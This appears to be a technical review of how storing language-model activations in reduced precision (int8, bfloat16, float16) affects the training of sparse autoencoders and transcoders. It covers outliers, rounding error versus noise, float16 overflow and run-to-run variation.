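In this Qwen model, the total variance is about 890 times the variance outside the dominant direction. A storage error that removed a tenth of the variance outside that direction would lower the overall explained variance by only about 0.01 percentage points, which few people would notice in a training log.

### One scale for a whole layer

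Suppose a document has 1,000 tokens and only the first contains the outlier of 600. If each token has its own scale, the first token loses 98% of its ordinary coordinates and the other 999 have errors of about 0.007%. If the whole layer shares one scale, the step is 4.7 for all 1,000 tokens, and each loses about 98% of its coordinates.

Based on the values that Sun, Chen and colleagues published, int8 with one scale for the whole array would round every value below 10 to zero in LLaMA2-7B, every value below 5 in LLaMA2-13B and every value below 28 in Mixtral. Only 1% of the values exceed 1.1, 1.9 and 3.0 respectively, so more than 99% of each array would be zeros.

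Using a separate scale for each token therefore limits the damage from massive activations, but not from outlier dimensions, because most tokens have them. Using a separate scale for each coordinate limits both, because only values in the few coordinates with massive activations are stored more coarsely.

The range of values also depends on where the activations are recorded. Most current models apply RMSNorm before each sublayer, which divides the vector by its root-mean-square value. Before any learned rescaling, no coordinate of the normalised vector can exceed the square root of the width, which is 48 for 2,304 coordinates. A transcoder that takes the normalised MLP input therefore needs a cache with a much smaller range than an SAE on the residual stream. The token with the massive activation still fits an integer grid poorly, because normalisation shrinks its ordinary coordinates along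 with the large ones.

### Rounding error compared with noise of the same size

If rounding errors behaved like random noise, only their size would matter. Sathyanarayanan and Xu ran their single-block comparison of real rounding and matched Gaussian noise on 12 Pythia, GPT-2, Gemma 2 and Qwen3 models with 70 million to 12 billion parameters.

The table shows the median, over models and depths, of perplexity with real rounding divided by perplexity with the matched noise. A value of 1 means rounding does no more harm than the noise.

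| Values that share a scale | 8 bits | 6 bits | 4 bits | 3 bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One coordinate, all tokens | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.01 |
| One token | 1.00 | 1.00 | 2.25 | 37 |
| Whole tensor | 31 | 231 | 656 | 856 |

Rounding to 8 bits was almost harmless when each token had its own scale. On the four models that took every test, median perplexity rose from 21.6 to 22.0, and the models kept all of their accuracy on the copying test. When the whole tensor shared one scale, 8-bit rounding reduced copying accuracy to zero, whereas noise of the same size left 68% of the original accuracy. This is strong evidence against using a single scale per layer in an int8 cache, although it comes from running models, not from testing dictionaries.

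At 4 bits with one scale per token, the ratio was 1.01 for Pythia 70M, 2.2 for Qwen3 8B, 14.6 for Gemma 2 9B and 356 for Pythia 12B. With differences this large, a 4-bit test on one model is little help in predicting the result on another.

To find out what makes the real error worse, Sathyanarayanan and Xu kept the size of each error but flipped its sign at random. At 4 bits, the flipped errors caused only 16% of the extra perplexity that real rounding caused, about the same as Gaussian noise (17%). Moving the errors to different tokens had a similar effect (20%). As they increased the share of randomised signs from 0 to 100%, the models' copying accuracy rose smoothly from 73% to 95% of its original level, the same as with Gaussian noise.

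The signs of the errors matter because random errors mostly cancel when coordinates are added together, while deadzone errors all oppose the signal and add up. Suppose a concept adds 0.2 to each of 100 coordinates that are otherwise near zero. A later part of the model, or an SAE's encoder, detects the concept by multiplying each of those coordinates by 0.1 and adding the results, which gives 2.0. With a step of 4.7, all 100 coordinates become zero and the sum is 0. If the sign of each error is random instead, each coordinate becomes either 0 or 0.4, and the sum is 2.0, give or take 0.2. The squared error is the same in both cases.

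Rounding reduced accuracy more on in-context retrieval than on copying. In the retrieval test, the model must recall the value for a given key from a list of random key–value pairs. With 4-bit rounding at one block, the models kept 27% of their retrieval accuracy, against 68% for copying. With 3-bit rounding they kept none of their retrieval accuracy, but they kept 22% with Gaussian noise of the same size and 19% with randomly flipped errors. The retrieval figures are less certain because the unmodified models answered only 27% to 46% of the items correctly and the margin of error was about six percentage points.

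Sathyanarayanan and Xu conclude that deleting small values harms retrieval far more than noise of the same size. The single-block test supports this, but their results for fully quantised models are mixed. They rounded the inputs of every linear layer in two models to 6 bits, then applied parts of the error, or matched noise, separately. The table gives the damage from each as a share of the damage from the full rounding error.

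| Model and test | Deadzone errors alone | Matched Gaussian noise |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B, copying | 66% | 54% |
| Qwen3-1.7B, copying | 53% | 47% |
| Llama-3.2-3B, retrieval | 54% | 59% |
| Qwen3-1.7B, retrieval | 125% | 102% |

Noise did about half as much damage as rounding to copying in both models, but just as much damage to retrieval in Qwen3-1.7B. The evidence that deletion is worse than noise is therefore solid for copying and for a single rounded block, but weaker for retrieval when the whole model is quantised.

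Real rounding can also do less damage than noise. After a rotation that spread out the outliers, 4-bit rounding made Llama-3.2-3B miss 227 of the 777 trivia questions it had answered correctly. Gaussian noise with the same total size made it miss 506, at nearly the same perplexity. Errors with flipped signs made it miss 242, so the signs made little difference here. Rounding did less damage than the noise because of how the size of its error was spread over the coordinates.

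### What the crest factor predicts

The crest factor, a vector's largest absolute value divided by its root-mean-square value, measures how extreme the vector's outliers are. It is 1 if all coordinates have the same magnitude, and it can't exceed the square root of the width. The noise model's error formula depends on the crest factor and is accurate for the MLP input of Llama-3.2-3B, where the mean crest factor is 7.5. The formula predicts a 4-bit error of 9.5% of the squared length, and Sathyanarayanan and Xu measured 10.0%.

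Transcoders learn from MLP inputs. Across the five models in that part of the study, these inputs had mean crest factors of 7.5 to 21.6, excluding the first token. At 8 bits with one scale per token, the formula gives errors of 0.03% to 0.24%, which are small compared with the variance that dictionaries leave unexplained.

At higher crest factors and fewer bits, the crest factor no longer ranks inputs correctly by error. In Qwen3-1.7B, the crest factor is 15.7 for the MLP input and 28.3 for the input to the MLP's last matrix multiplication. The second input would be expected to have a much larger 4-bit error, but its measured error was 24.3%, compared with 29.6% for the first.

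The crest factor also understates how much more is lost in the 2,304-coordinate example when the outlier grows from 60 to 600. It rises by less than a third, from 37 to 48, the maximum for that width, while the share of ordinary coordinates that become zero rises from 19% to 98%. Comparing the step with the spread of the ordinary coordinates is more informative. With an outlier of 60, their standard deviation is about two steps, so their values fall on several grid levels and the error resembles noise. With an outlier of 600, it is about a fifth of a step, below the threshold of roughly a third that Rapp and colleagues found for doing without dither.

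The crest factor also doesn't predict which abilities a model will lose. Sathyanarayanan and Xu compared models quantised without rotation with rotated versions that had similar perplexity. Qwen3-1.7B lost the most on benchmarks relative to its rotated version, although rounding to 4 bits had deleted the smallest share of its squared length (19%). Llama-3.2-3B lost 31% and showed no such gap. They treat a high crest factor as a warning sign, not a predictor of benchmark scores. For a cache, it makes sense to report the crest factor together with the share of values that become zero, which takes one extra line of code.

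### Dropping the first token

Since massive activations often sit on the first token, a simple remedy is to leave that token out of the file. This would work well in LLaMA2-13B, where only the first token has massive activations and the next largest value in the example above is 51. The step for a whole-layer int8 scale would fall from 10 to at most 0.4, and more than half of the values would stay nonzero instead of fewer than 1%.

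In LLaMA2-7B it would achieve much less, because the first period or newline also has massive activations. Two of the four largest values (2,622, 1,547, 802 and 477) belong to that token, so its largest value is at least 802. The step would therefore still be at least 6.3, and more than 99% of the values would still become zero.

Delisle and Tan measured how much of the variance lies along the dominant direction with and without the first token. A share that stays near 90% or above without that token strongly suggests that other tokens have massive activations too, although they did not measure the largest value itself.

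| Model | All tokens | Without the first token |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 96.7% | 3.9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, with start marker | 96.6% | 2.9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, without start marker | 98.2% | 91.3% |
| Pythia-1.4B | 95.7% | 91.6% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 99.9% | 99.7% |

The start marker is a special token that many models expect before the text. Llama-3.1-8B gives completely different results with and without it, and *House of Cards* (2024) describes a similar effect in Mistral-7B. Mistral-7B's massive activations appear at the start marker if there is one, and otherwise at the first period rather than the first token. In Gemma 2 2B, removing the token at position zero reduced the dominant share only from 77% to 67%, but removing all special tokens reduced it to 15%. Filtering by token type is therefore safer than filtering by position.

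Filtering by size is more general, but a cutoff that works at one layer can fail at another. The Qwen Scope SAEs were trained without extremely large activations, though their makers don't give the cutoff. Delisle and Tan tried several cutoffs on Qwen3-8B. At layer 7, removing every activation longer than five times the median length took out 0.8% of the tokens and cut the dominant share from 99.7% to 2.9%. At layer 30, a cutoff of 20 times the median removed nothing, and the share stayed at 75%.

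Dropping tokens with very large activations from the training data causes errors when the dictionary is used on a live model, which still produces those activations. Delisle and Tan trained SAEs on unrounded activations after removing those with a norm more than ten times the median. For GPT-2, reconstruction of ordinary tokens was about as good as before. Across all tokens, however, the squared error was 3.5 times the variance, and the model's loss with the reconstruction in place rose from 4.11 to 5.32. Such a dictionary is usable only if the first token bypasses it, and any circuit claim involving attention sinks would rest on tokens that were left out of the dictionary's training.

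Leaving out tokens does not remove outlier dimensions, and how much harm these would still do under a single scale is unknown. Sathyanarayanan and Xu excluded the first position from their statistics, but its massive activation still helped set the scale for the whole tensor, so their 8-bit result combines the effects of both kinds of outlier. Separating these effects would require repeating the test with the first token removed before the scale is computed, then training dictionaries on the rounded files.

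## Is sixteen-bit storage safe?

Storing each number in two bytes instead of four would have shrunk Gemma Scope's cache from 20 PiB to about 10. Whether this loses information depends mainly on the format in which the model computed its activations.

### When the file is an exact copy

If a model computes in bfloat16, saving its activations in that format loses nothing. Saving them in float32 only adds 16 zero bits to each number. Several recent SAE projects start from such a model. *Sparse Autoencoder Attribution Graphs Are Decided at the Margin* (2026) took activations in bfloat16 and converted them to float32 for training. *Inference and learning in sparse autoencoders as natural gradient flow* (2026) describes float32 SAEs trained on activations from a bfloat16 copy of Gemma 2 2B. In both cases, a bfloat16 cache could supply exactly the same training data as a float32 one in half the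 space.

| Model computes in | Saved as bfloat16 | Saved as float16 |
|---|---|---|
| bfloat16 | No loss | No loss within float16's range |
| float16 | Loses three of the ten fraction bits | No loss |
| float32 | Error of up to 0.4% of each value | Error of up to 0.05% within float16's range |

Float16 has more fraction bits than bfloat16, so it can exactly represent any bfloat16 number with a magnitude between about 0.000008 and 65,504. Smaller numbers change by at most 0.00000003, which is negligible, but larger ones become infinite.

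Saving a bfloat16 model's activations in bfloat16 doesn't always give an exact copy. Some software computes the normalisation layers in float32, so activations recorded there may have more precision than bfloat16 can store. Subtracting the mean or rescaling the vector before saving usually produces numbers that bfloat16 can't hold exactly, so it is safer to save the raw activations and process them after reading.

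### What a cast from float32 costs

Lieberum and colleagues used 32-bit precision in all their experiments, so storing their activations in bfloat16 would have rounded them. By the error formula for floating-point formats, the rounding error would typically have been about 0.16% of a vector's length, which makes the squared error about 0.0003% of the squared length. The SAEs that Koriagin and colleagues trained left 28% to 36% of the variance unexplained, which is roughly a hundred thousand times that percentage.

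The loss can be larger in an outlier dimension, because bfloat16's rounding error grows with the size of a number, while a dictionary learns mostly from how the number varies between tokens. Neighbouring bfloat16 values near 100 are 0.5 apart, so if a coordinate has a mean of 100 and a standard deviation of 1, rounding adds an error whose variance is about 2% of the coordinate's. In float16, the gap is 0.0625 and the added variance is about 0.03%. Near 2,622, the largest activation in LLaMA2-7B, neighbouring bfloat16 values are 16 apart.

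These gaps don't matter for storage if the model itself runs in bfloat16, because the model can't represent anything finer at that point either.

### Where float16 fails

Float16's extra precision is useful only if every activation fits within its range, and some activations in Google's Gemma 3 models don't. Daniel and Michael (2025), in *Fine-tune & Run Gemma 3*, a post from the company Unsloth, reported activations above float16's limit of 65,504 in models from 1 billion to 27 billion parameters. These activations did not overflow in bfloat16.

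A check of one early layer can miss the failure. In *Same Probe, Different Numbers*, Khatri (2026) ran the 4-billion-parameter model in float16 and recorded activations at four of its 34 layers. The activations after the third layer were finite on the prompt, but those at layers 17, 26 and 34 were all NaN ("not a number", the result of an undefined calculation).

Hossen, Rahman and colleagues (2026), in *Who Pays for Efficient Inference?*, got invalid outputs from the same model on two datasets but valid ones on a third. Khatri's runs failed on every dataset, so the software or the prompt format probably matters as well. The program may also keep running without reporting an error. In *Evaluating Ukrainian Grammatical Competence in Language Models* (2026), three 12-billion-parameter models returned NaN for all 1,444 test scores, which a careless evaluation would have counted as wrong answers.

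Vision models can overflow float16 too. *What Input Resolution Is Required for Bird Species Identification* (2026) reports a value of 356,409 in the image model DINOv2-L. The float16 version returned the same output for every image but ran twice as fast as the correct float32 version, so a speed test would not have revealed the fault.

*Demystifying Numerical Instability in LLM Inference* (2026) describes float16 overflow as very infrequent and reports that no value in its tests reached 1,024. Values don't stay that small in all language models, since LLaMA2-70B has activations above 15,000. The paper's values may be smaller because it deals mainly with matrix multiplications. Models often normalise the inputs to these, whereas a residual stream cache holds the values before normalisation.

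All these failures happened while a model was running in float16, where later calculations can turn an infinity into whole vectors of NaN. Converting a finite activation to float16 for storage does less damage, because only the coordinates above the limit become infinite, though even one of them ruins a training batch. Dividing every number by a fixed power of two before the conversion prevents this, and a factor of 8 would be enough for the value of 356,409. Google DeepMind trained Gemma Scope 2 on the Gemma 3 family, and anyone caching activations from those models for similar work would need either this scaling or bfloat16.

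### The test that people cite

He, Shu and colleagues (2024), in *Llama Scope*, released 256 SAEs and transcoders covering every layer of Llama-3.1-8B. They report using bfloat16 for all activations and computations "without sacrificing accuracy". As support, they cite Lieberum and colleagues as showing that bfloat16 and float32 activations perform similarly.

In the cited test, Lieberum and colleagues used finished SAEs. They wanted to know whether people could save memory when inserting several SAEs into a model at once, as circuit analysis sometimes requires. For SAEs with different sparsity levels, they measured the rise in the language model's loss with the SAE and language model weights in float32, and again with both in bfloat16. The curves of loss against L0 were almost the same.

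Every SAE in that test was trained on float32 activations, so the comparison couldn't show whether rounding the training data stops a rare latent from forming. The test also averaged the loss over many tokens and left out special tokens such as the start marker, so it could easily miss damage to a few latents.

It does support the narrower conclusion that a dictionary trained on a float32 cache can reconstruct a bfloat16 model's activations with no noticeable loss of average quality, even when the dictionary's weights are also in bfloat16. The dictionary therefore tolerates small numerical differences between training and use. The mismatch would be similar or smaller for a dictionary trained on a bfloat16 cache and applied to a float32 model, so its average quality would probably not drop noticeably either.

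The Llama Scope SAEs are evidence that people can train useful dictionaries entirely in bfloat16. But He, Shu and colleagues didn't train float32 counterparts, so their results can't show whether the lower precision made the dictionaries worse. The results also don't show the effect of rounding a float32 cache, because the language model ran in bfloat16 and its activations needed no further rounding.

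### How much activations differ between runs

The same model, given the same text, often produces slightly different activations when the batch size or hardware changes, and storage error can be compared with these differences. They arise because computers round after each addition, so the order of a sum affects the result. If a program rounds every partial sum to bfloat16, adding 1 to 256 twice gives 256, but adding the two 1s first and then adding 256 gives 258. Graphics processors (GPUs) add numbers in different orders for different batch sizes.

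Khatri measured the effect in three models with batches of 4, 8 and 16 texts. The table shows the median difference at the last token of the prompt, as a share of the vector's length. The last row is calculated from the error formula rather than measured.

| Change | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen3-8B | Gemma-3-4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Batch size, model in float32 | 0 | 0 | 0.00005% |
| Batch size, model in float16 | 0.17% | 0.13% | Overflow |
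| Batch size, model in bfloat16 | 1.3% | 1.0% | 0.49% |
| Whole model from float32 to bfloat16 | 1.0% | 0.85% | 0.44% |
| Saved activation from float32 to bfloat16 | 0.16% | 0.16% | 0.16% |

Rounding a finished activation once introduces much less error than running the whole model in bfloat16, where every layer adds its own rounding. This single rounding changes the vector about a third as much as changing the batch size does in Gemma-3-4B, and about an eighth as much in Llama-3.1-8B. In squared error, which SAE training uses, the fractions are about a tenth and less than a fiftieth, respectively.

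Similarly, changing the batch size moved the typical single coordinate by three or four bfloat16 steps, while rounding to the nearest value moves it by at most half a step.

In Khatri's runs, the differences in activations between batch sizes behaved like random noise. The differences between batches of 4 and 8, 8 and 16, and 4 and 16 were all about equal. If batch size pushed activations steadily in one direction, the last would be the sum of the first two. The noise also barely grew from layer to layer.

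The Gemma figures are the best for comparing the effects of batch size and precision, because the float32 runs of the two larger models used a different GPU. Production systems often use batches much larger than 16, which could give different results.

Ong and colleagues compared bfloat16 activations across other changes in the computation. In one test, they ran Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on 2,000 prompts, first generating the text token by token and then processing it all at once. In the last layer, 99.2% of the 64 largest coordinates of each vector had the same exponent both times, meaning that they lay between the same two powers of two. Among all 4,096 coordinates, 91.5% had the same exponent, and about 0.6% differed by more than a factor of four, nearly all of them in the smaller half of each vector's values.

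Storage in bfloat16 changes a value by at most 0.4%, whether the value is small or large. Small values are often unreliable because they result from subtracting two nearly equal numbers, which leaves mostly rounding error, but storing a value involves no such subtraction.

Changing the GPU made little difference in these tests. At worst, 16 of the 128 largest values had mismatched exponents when both computations used an A100, and 18 did when the second used an RTX 4090. With different combinations of attention software, the worst case ranged from 12 to 28.

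The differences also affect the model's output. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) reports that the probability of the model's top token varied with batch size. Across four models and five sets of mathematics and coding problems, its standard deviation averaged 0.22 to 0.54 percentage points in bfloat16 and 0.03 to 0.08 in float16.

The yardstick is of limited use in float32, where activations hardly vary between runs. If a researcher runs the model in float32 and saves the results in bfloat16, the cast is by far the largest source of numerical error in the file. This is not a concern because people commonly run models in bfloat16, and a dictionary that couldn't tolerate the cast would also give different results on the live model whenever the batch size changed.

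Such changes might already affect some latents. Khatri tested probes, which are small classifiers that read a property such as sentiment from an activation. In bfloat16, a new batch size changed 0.14% of the probes' answers on prompts and 2.1% of the model's next-token choices. A probe usually favors one answer by a clear margin, while the top candidates for the next token are often nearly tied. Latents near the cutoff of a TopK SAE are similarly close, so whether they are on or off is probably less stable than a probe's answer.

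Any comparison of this kind needs fixed text. When the models generated their own text in bfloat16, changing the batch size changed the token at position 20 in 25% of cases. The activations then differed because the text did. At that position, 13.2% of the probes' answers changed when the texts had diverged, compared with 0.28% when they hadn't.

### No matched training run

Nobody appears to have published an experiment that trains the same dictionary on a float32 cache and on a bfloat16 copy. In the closest comparison for SAEs, chanind-goodfire varied the precision inside the trainer but ran both language models in bfloat16.

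Khatri's probes come closer in one respect, because separate probes were trained on float32, float16 and bfloat16 activations. When each was tested at its training precision, their accuracies differed by at most 0.4 percentage points. But these probes were trained on labelled examples to detect only one property, whereas an SAE must find thousands of directions without labels, some of them from very few examples.

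Bfloat16 is a reasonable choice for caching activations even when the model runs in float32. Its rounding error is much smaller than SAE reconstruction error, and smaller than the differences between ordinary bfloat16 runs. The evidence is weaker for rare latents and for small variations in outlier dimensions, where averages over whole vectors are not very informative.

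## What does training on rounded activations do to reconstruction error and learned features?

Storing an activation in bfloat16 changes it by about 0.16% of its length. An 8-bit cache can change it by more than 10% if the cache contains a large outlier. Even an error that large should barely affect the learned features if it behaves like independent noise, but otherwise it can seriously distort them. Direct evidence is limited to a few reconstruction figures from one software library, with none on learned features.

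### What independent noise would do

Write the stored activation as x̃ = x + e. Suppose that the error e averages zero, is independent of x, and has the same variance τ² in every coordinate, with no correlation between coordinates. For rounding to nearest with step s, τ is s/√12. The covariance matrix, which describes how much the activations vary in each direction, then changes from C to

C̃ = C + τ²I

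where I is the identity matrix. Every direction gains the same variance, so the directions in which the activations vary most stay where they were, in the same order.

A single latent picks up only the part of the error that lies along its own direction. For a direction d of length one,

variance of d · e = τ²

however many coordinates the vector has. The whole error vector is much longer, about τ√n for n coordinates, but almost all of it is perpendicular to d.

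The earlier example of 2,304 ordinary coordinates and an outlier of 60 had an 8-bit step of 0.47, which gives τ = 0.136. The ordinary coordinates form a vector of length 48, and the error has length 6.5, or 13.6% of that. A latent with an activation of 5 contributes a vector shorter than the error, yet the error typically changes the latent's value by only 0.136, which is less than 3%.

The decoder directions hardly move either. Given the latents' activations f, the decoder that minimises the squared error on rounded data is

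W̃ = E[x̃ fᵀ] E[f fᵀ]⁻¹ = W + E[e fᵀ] E[f fᵀ]⁻¹

where E denotes an average over tokens and W is the best decoder for the original data. The last term vanishes if the error is uncorrelated with the latents. In practice there is a slight correlation, because the encoder reads the rounded vector. This tilts each decoder direction towards the matching encoder direction, but for a latent with an activation of 5 the tilt is less than 0.1%.

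Rounding also only slightly increases the amount of data a dictionary needs. When the dictionary learns one latent, the rest of the activation already acts as noise, and rounding increases the variance of that noise by about 2%.

As a share of squared length, the rounding error in this example is 1.9%. Most dictionaries leave far more than that unexplained:

| Dictionary | Variance left unexplained |
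|---|---|
| Koriagin and colleagues, SAEs on Llama-3.1 8B | 28% to 36% |
| Draye and colleagues, CLT on Llama-3.2-1B | 25% |
| chanind-goodfire, full-precision SAE on Gemma 2 2B | 18.5% |
| Delisle and Tan, SAEs on several models, outside the dominant direction | 12% to 33% |

A sparse dictionary also filters out most of the rounding error, so its reconstructions are much less noisy than the stored activations. With 50 active latents, an SAE can reproduce little more than the part of the error that lies along those latents' 50 directions. That part has a squared length of about 0.9, compared with 43 for the whole error.

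### Weak latents and hard cutoffs

Independent noise hides latents whose activations are about as small as the noise. A concept's activation of 0.3, for example, is only 2.2 standard deviations above zero, and noise alone exceeds 0.3 on 1.4% of tokens. If the concept occurs once in 10,000 tokens, false alarms outnumber real cases by about 140 to 1.

A latent with an activation of 5 is 37 standard deviations above the noise even if it rarely fires, so rarity alone isn't a problem here. Losing the weak latent may not matter much anyway, because it contributes only 0.09 to a squared length of 2,304. An SAE limited to 50 latents per token would probably have left it out.

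Noise can change whether a latent near its cutoff is active. For example, if a JumpReLU latent has a threshold of 1.0, an encoder direction of length one, and a value of 1.05 on some token, noise with a standard deviation of 0.136 switches it off 36% of the time. At a value of 1.5, the chance is about 0.01%. Longer encoder vectors amplify the noise in proportion to their length.

A TopK SAE keeps a fixed number of latents active, so one must turn off whenever another turns on. If rounding swaps two latents with nearly equal activations, the reconstruction error barely changes, and over millions of training tokens such swaps should mostly average out. They matter more to someone reading the latents on a single prompt, because a swap changes which ones are active.

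### Errors that repeat

The noise argument fails if an activation recurs with the same error each time. In many models, the activation before the first layer depends only on the token, so every "the" in the cache has the same rounding error. At any given layer, a start marker also has the same rounding error every time, because it always comes first.

The dictionary can learn latents for such errors. In the example, a repeated error has a squared length of 43, while a real latent with an activation of 5 accounts for 25. Because the dictionary is trained to reconstruct the rounded vector, a latent devoted to the error would reduce the loss more than the real latent does every time that token occurs.

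A repeated error can also change the direction of a real latent. Suppose a latent with an activation of 5 fires only on tokens that all have the same error. Its best direction is then the sum of the true direction and the error, which has a cosine similarity of only 0.61 with the true direction (1 would mean identical directions).

Rounding errors usually don't repeat across contexts, because they differ once an activation naturally varies by more than about a third of a rounding step. In the example, a third of a step is 0.16, and most activations in the middle of a model probably vary more than that from one context to the next. Repeated errors are therefore mainly a risk at the embedding layer, at start markers, and wherever the rounding is very coarse.

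None of the calculations above apply when the rounding step is so large that most coordinates round to zero, as they did with the outlier of 600.

Training repeatedly on a small cache also repeats every rounding error. It repeats the activations as well, so a large dictionary could overfit the cache even without rounding.

### What dictionary learning theory guarantees

Signal processing researchers studied noisy dictionary learning long before anyone applied SAEs to language models. Gribonval, Jenatton and Bach (2014), in *Sparse and spurious*, assume that each data vector is a combination of k columns of a true dictionary D, plus noise:

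x = Dα + ε

Here the coefficients α play the same role as latent activations. The noise has equal variance in every direction and is uncorrelated with the coefficients, as in the calculation above. The learning method minimises squared error plus λ times the sum of the absolute coefficients, much as early SAE training did. The question is whether this loss has a local minimum near D.

For a dictionary D of perpendicular directions, given unlimited data and a suitable λ, the loss has a local minimum exactly at D if the noise vector is always shorter than a quarter of the smallest nonzero coefficient and no more than one in 64 directions is active at once. With limited data, the guarantee is approximate, and halving the error in the learned dictionary takes about four times as many examples. If the directions aren't perpendicular, the theorem guarantees only that there is a minimum within some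 distance of D, which grows with the noise.

Real SAEs could not come close to meeting these conditions, because the theorem requires each individual coefficient to be large relative to the length of the whole noise vector. In the running example, the noise has length 6.5, so every coefficient would have to exceed 26, but with 50 roughly equal latents active at once, a typical coefficient would be about 7.

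The limit on overlap is just as demanding. The absolute cosine similarities between any direction and any k others must add up to no more than 1/4. Random directions in 2,304 dimensions have an average absolute similarity of 0.017, so the similarities between one direction and 50 others add up to about 0.8.

These conditions are sufficient but not necessary, so an SAE may still work when they don't hold. The theorem shows that, in favourable cases, small independent noise moves the solution only slightly, but it doesn't show that training will find that solution.

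Chidambaram, Wu and colleagues (2023) prove in *Hiding Data Helps* that a dictionary with far more columns than the true one can reconstruct noisy data better than the true dictionary does, while failing to contain the true directions. This can happen even with unlimited data, a perfect search for the best sparse combination, and a signal of any strength.

The construction uses columns that each mix two true directions, so a combination of k columns can replace a combination of 2k true directions. The signal needs only k of those directions, which leaves the other k available to fit noise.

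This result may matter little for SAEs in practice. The proof uses on the order of p²n columns, where p is the number of true directions and n is the number of coordinates. With 10,000 true directions and 2,304 coordinates, that is about 230 billion columns, whereas the largest SAEs have millions of latents. The possible gain is also small, on the order of kτ². In the example, that is about 0.9 out of a squared length of 2,304, or 0.04%.

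Chidambaram and colleagues also propose hiding some of the coordinates as a remedy. The algorithm chooses the sparse combination using only the visible coordinates, and the loss measures the error on the hidden ones. Fitting independent noise in the visible coordinates then gives no advantage. In their experiments, this recovered the true dictionary better than the usual loss, especially when the learned dictionary was much too large.

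Transcoders have a similar protection built in, because they predict one vector from another and the two have separate rounding errors. Copying the input's error doesn't reduce the loss the way it does in an SAE, where the input and target contain the same error.

Even without rounding, good reconstruction is weak evidence that an SAE has found the true features. *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) proves that an SAE can fully recover the true features when they are so sparse that almost every input contains only one, but real activations combine many features.

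*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) tested whether SAEs could recover known directions from synthetic data. Each vector had 100 coordinates and combined a few of 3,200 directions. The SAEs had 3,200 latents and an L0 of 20, matching the data. BatchTopK SAEs, JumpReLU SAEs and Matryoshka SAEs, the last of which use nested dictionaries, explained 67% to 73% of the variance but recovered almost none of the true directions. SAEs trained on rounded and unrounded activations could therefore have equal reconstruction scores and still learn different features.

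### Testing on rounded data hides what rounding removed

Researchers usually test a dictionary on held-out activations. If these come from the same cache as the training data, they contain rounding errors too, so the score can be misleading.

The table shows how two kinds of rounding error would affect an SAE with 50 active latents that leaves 25% of the variance unexplained when trained and tested on original activations. The noise is the 1.9% error from the running example. In the last row, rounding deletes small values that hold 20% of the variance, and the dictionary can't restore any of them. That 20% is near the low end of what 4-bit rounding deleted from some MLP activations in Sathyanarayanan and Xu's tests.

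| Training data | Unexplained, tested on rounded activations | Unexplained, tested on original activations |
|---|---|---|
| Original | – | 25% |
| Rounded, error like independent noise | 26.3% | 25.04% |
| Rounded, small values deleted | 25% | 40% |

If rounding adds independent noise, testing on rounded data makes the dictionary look slightly worse than it is, because the dictionary can't reproduce random errors. The same test doesn't reveal the loss when rounding deletes a fifth of the values, because the dictionary has learned the remaining values as well as before and the deleted ones are missing from the test data too.

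The remedy is to feed unrounded activations to the dictionary and compare its output with those same vectors, which gives the last column of the table. A million unrounded activations with 2,304 coordinates each take up 9 GB in float32, a tiny fraction of a full cache. If the activations have one dominant direction, the test should also report the error outside that direction.

### The figures from CLT-Forge

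Only Draye and colleagues appear to have reported how an 8-bit cache affects a trained dictionary. Their library, CLT-Forge, sets each layer's int8 step from the largest absolute value in that layer. It saves the codes in fixed-size chunks, each with its own scale for every layer, and compresses each chunk separately with zstd.

All the tokens in a chunk therefore share one step size per layer, much like the whole-tensor scale that did the most harm in Sathyanarayanan and Xu's tests. But an extreme value affects only the chunk that contains it.

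The team used this scheme on 300 million tokens from Llama-3.2-1B. Two versions of their paper describe the results differently:

| | March 2026 | July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Reduction in storage with int8 | 4 to 7 times | Up to 3.6 times |
| Size of the Llama cache | About 20 TB to 4 TB | About 20 TB to 4 TB |
| Error in the activations | 2% to 3% drop in reconstruction quality | 12.5% reconstruction error |
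| Effect on the CLT | Similar to the effect on the activations | Not given as a separate figure |

Neither version defines its error measure. If an error is 12.5% of a vector's length, the squared error is 1.6% of the squared length. If the July figure is a share of length and the March figure is a share of squared length, the two nearly agree. If both use the same measure, the July error is four to six times as large as the March error.

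The file size offers a rough check. Shrinking 16-bit numbers fivefold leaves 3.2 bits for each. For Gaussian values and an ideal compressor, that corresponds to a step of 0.45 standard deviations and an error of 13% of the length, or 1.7% of the squared length, which fits the first reading well. However, the July paper's ratio of 3.6 would imply an error of only 5.5% of the length, and that ratio doesn't match the fivefold reduction from 20 TB to 4 TB.

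At two bytes per number, 20 TB holds one vector per layer for 300 million tokens, but a CLT needs both the input and the output of every MLP. If the 4 TB file holds both, each number takes only 1.6 bits. The same calculation then gives an error of about 40% of a vector's length, or 16% of its squared length, so the 12.5% figure would look more like a share of squared length.

The March version reports reductions of 7 to 12 times for 4-bit and 2-bit codes, which are also hard to explain. With 2-bit codes, the step would equal the largest value in the layer, so nearly every number would become zero and zstd should shrink the file far more than twelvefold. The software may set its scales differently than the paper describes. Draye and colleagues' code page describes compression as optional, with savings of 4 to 8 times, and gives no error figure.

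The effect on the CLT is the most relevant result, but the paper reports it in a single sentence. It doesn't state how many training runs were compared or whether the test activations were rounded. If they were, noise in the test data could account for much of the 2% to 3% drop. In the example above, such noise added 1.3 percentage points to the unexplained variance, even though the dictionary was essentially as good as before.

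An average over 16 layers could also hide serious damage to one of them. If the cache includes tokens with massive activations, the early MLP that produces them could have almost all its other outputs in the chunk rounded to zero, while the other 15 layers looked normal. Per-layer errors would reveal this, but neither version reports them.

The result is still mildly encouraging. A loss of 2% to 3% is small compared with the 25% of variance that the finished CLT leaves unexplained, and it is about what we would expect from the noise argument. But Draye and colleagues didn't compare the latents of CLTs trained with and without rounding, so the result doesn't show whether the features changed.

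### How much dictionaries differ without any rounding

Comparing latents requires a baseline, because two dictionaries differ a lot even when trained on identical data. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained pairs of SAEs that differed only in the random seed for their initial weights. For the sixth MLP of Pythia 160M, both SAEs had about 32,000 latents and saw the same 8 billion tokens in the same order.

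To compare two SAEs, they matched their latents one-to-one, choosing the matches that gave the highest average cosine similarity. They did this separately for the encoder and decoder directions. A latent counts as shared if it has the same partner in both matchings and a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 in each.

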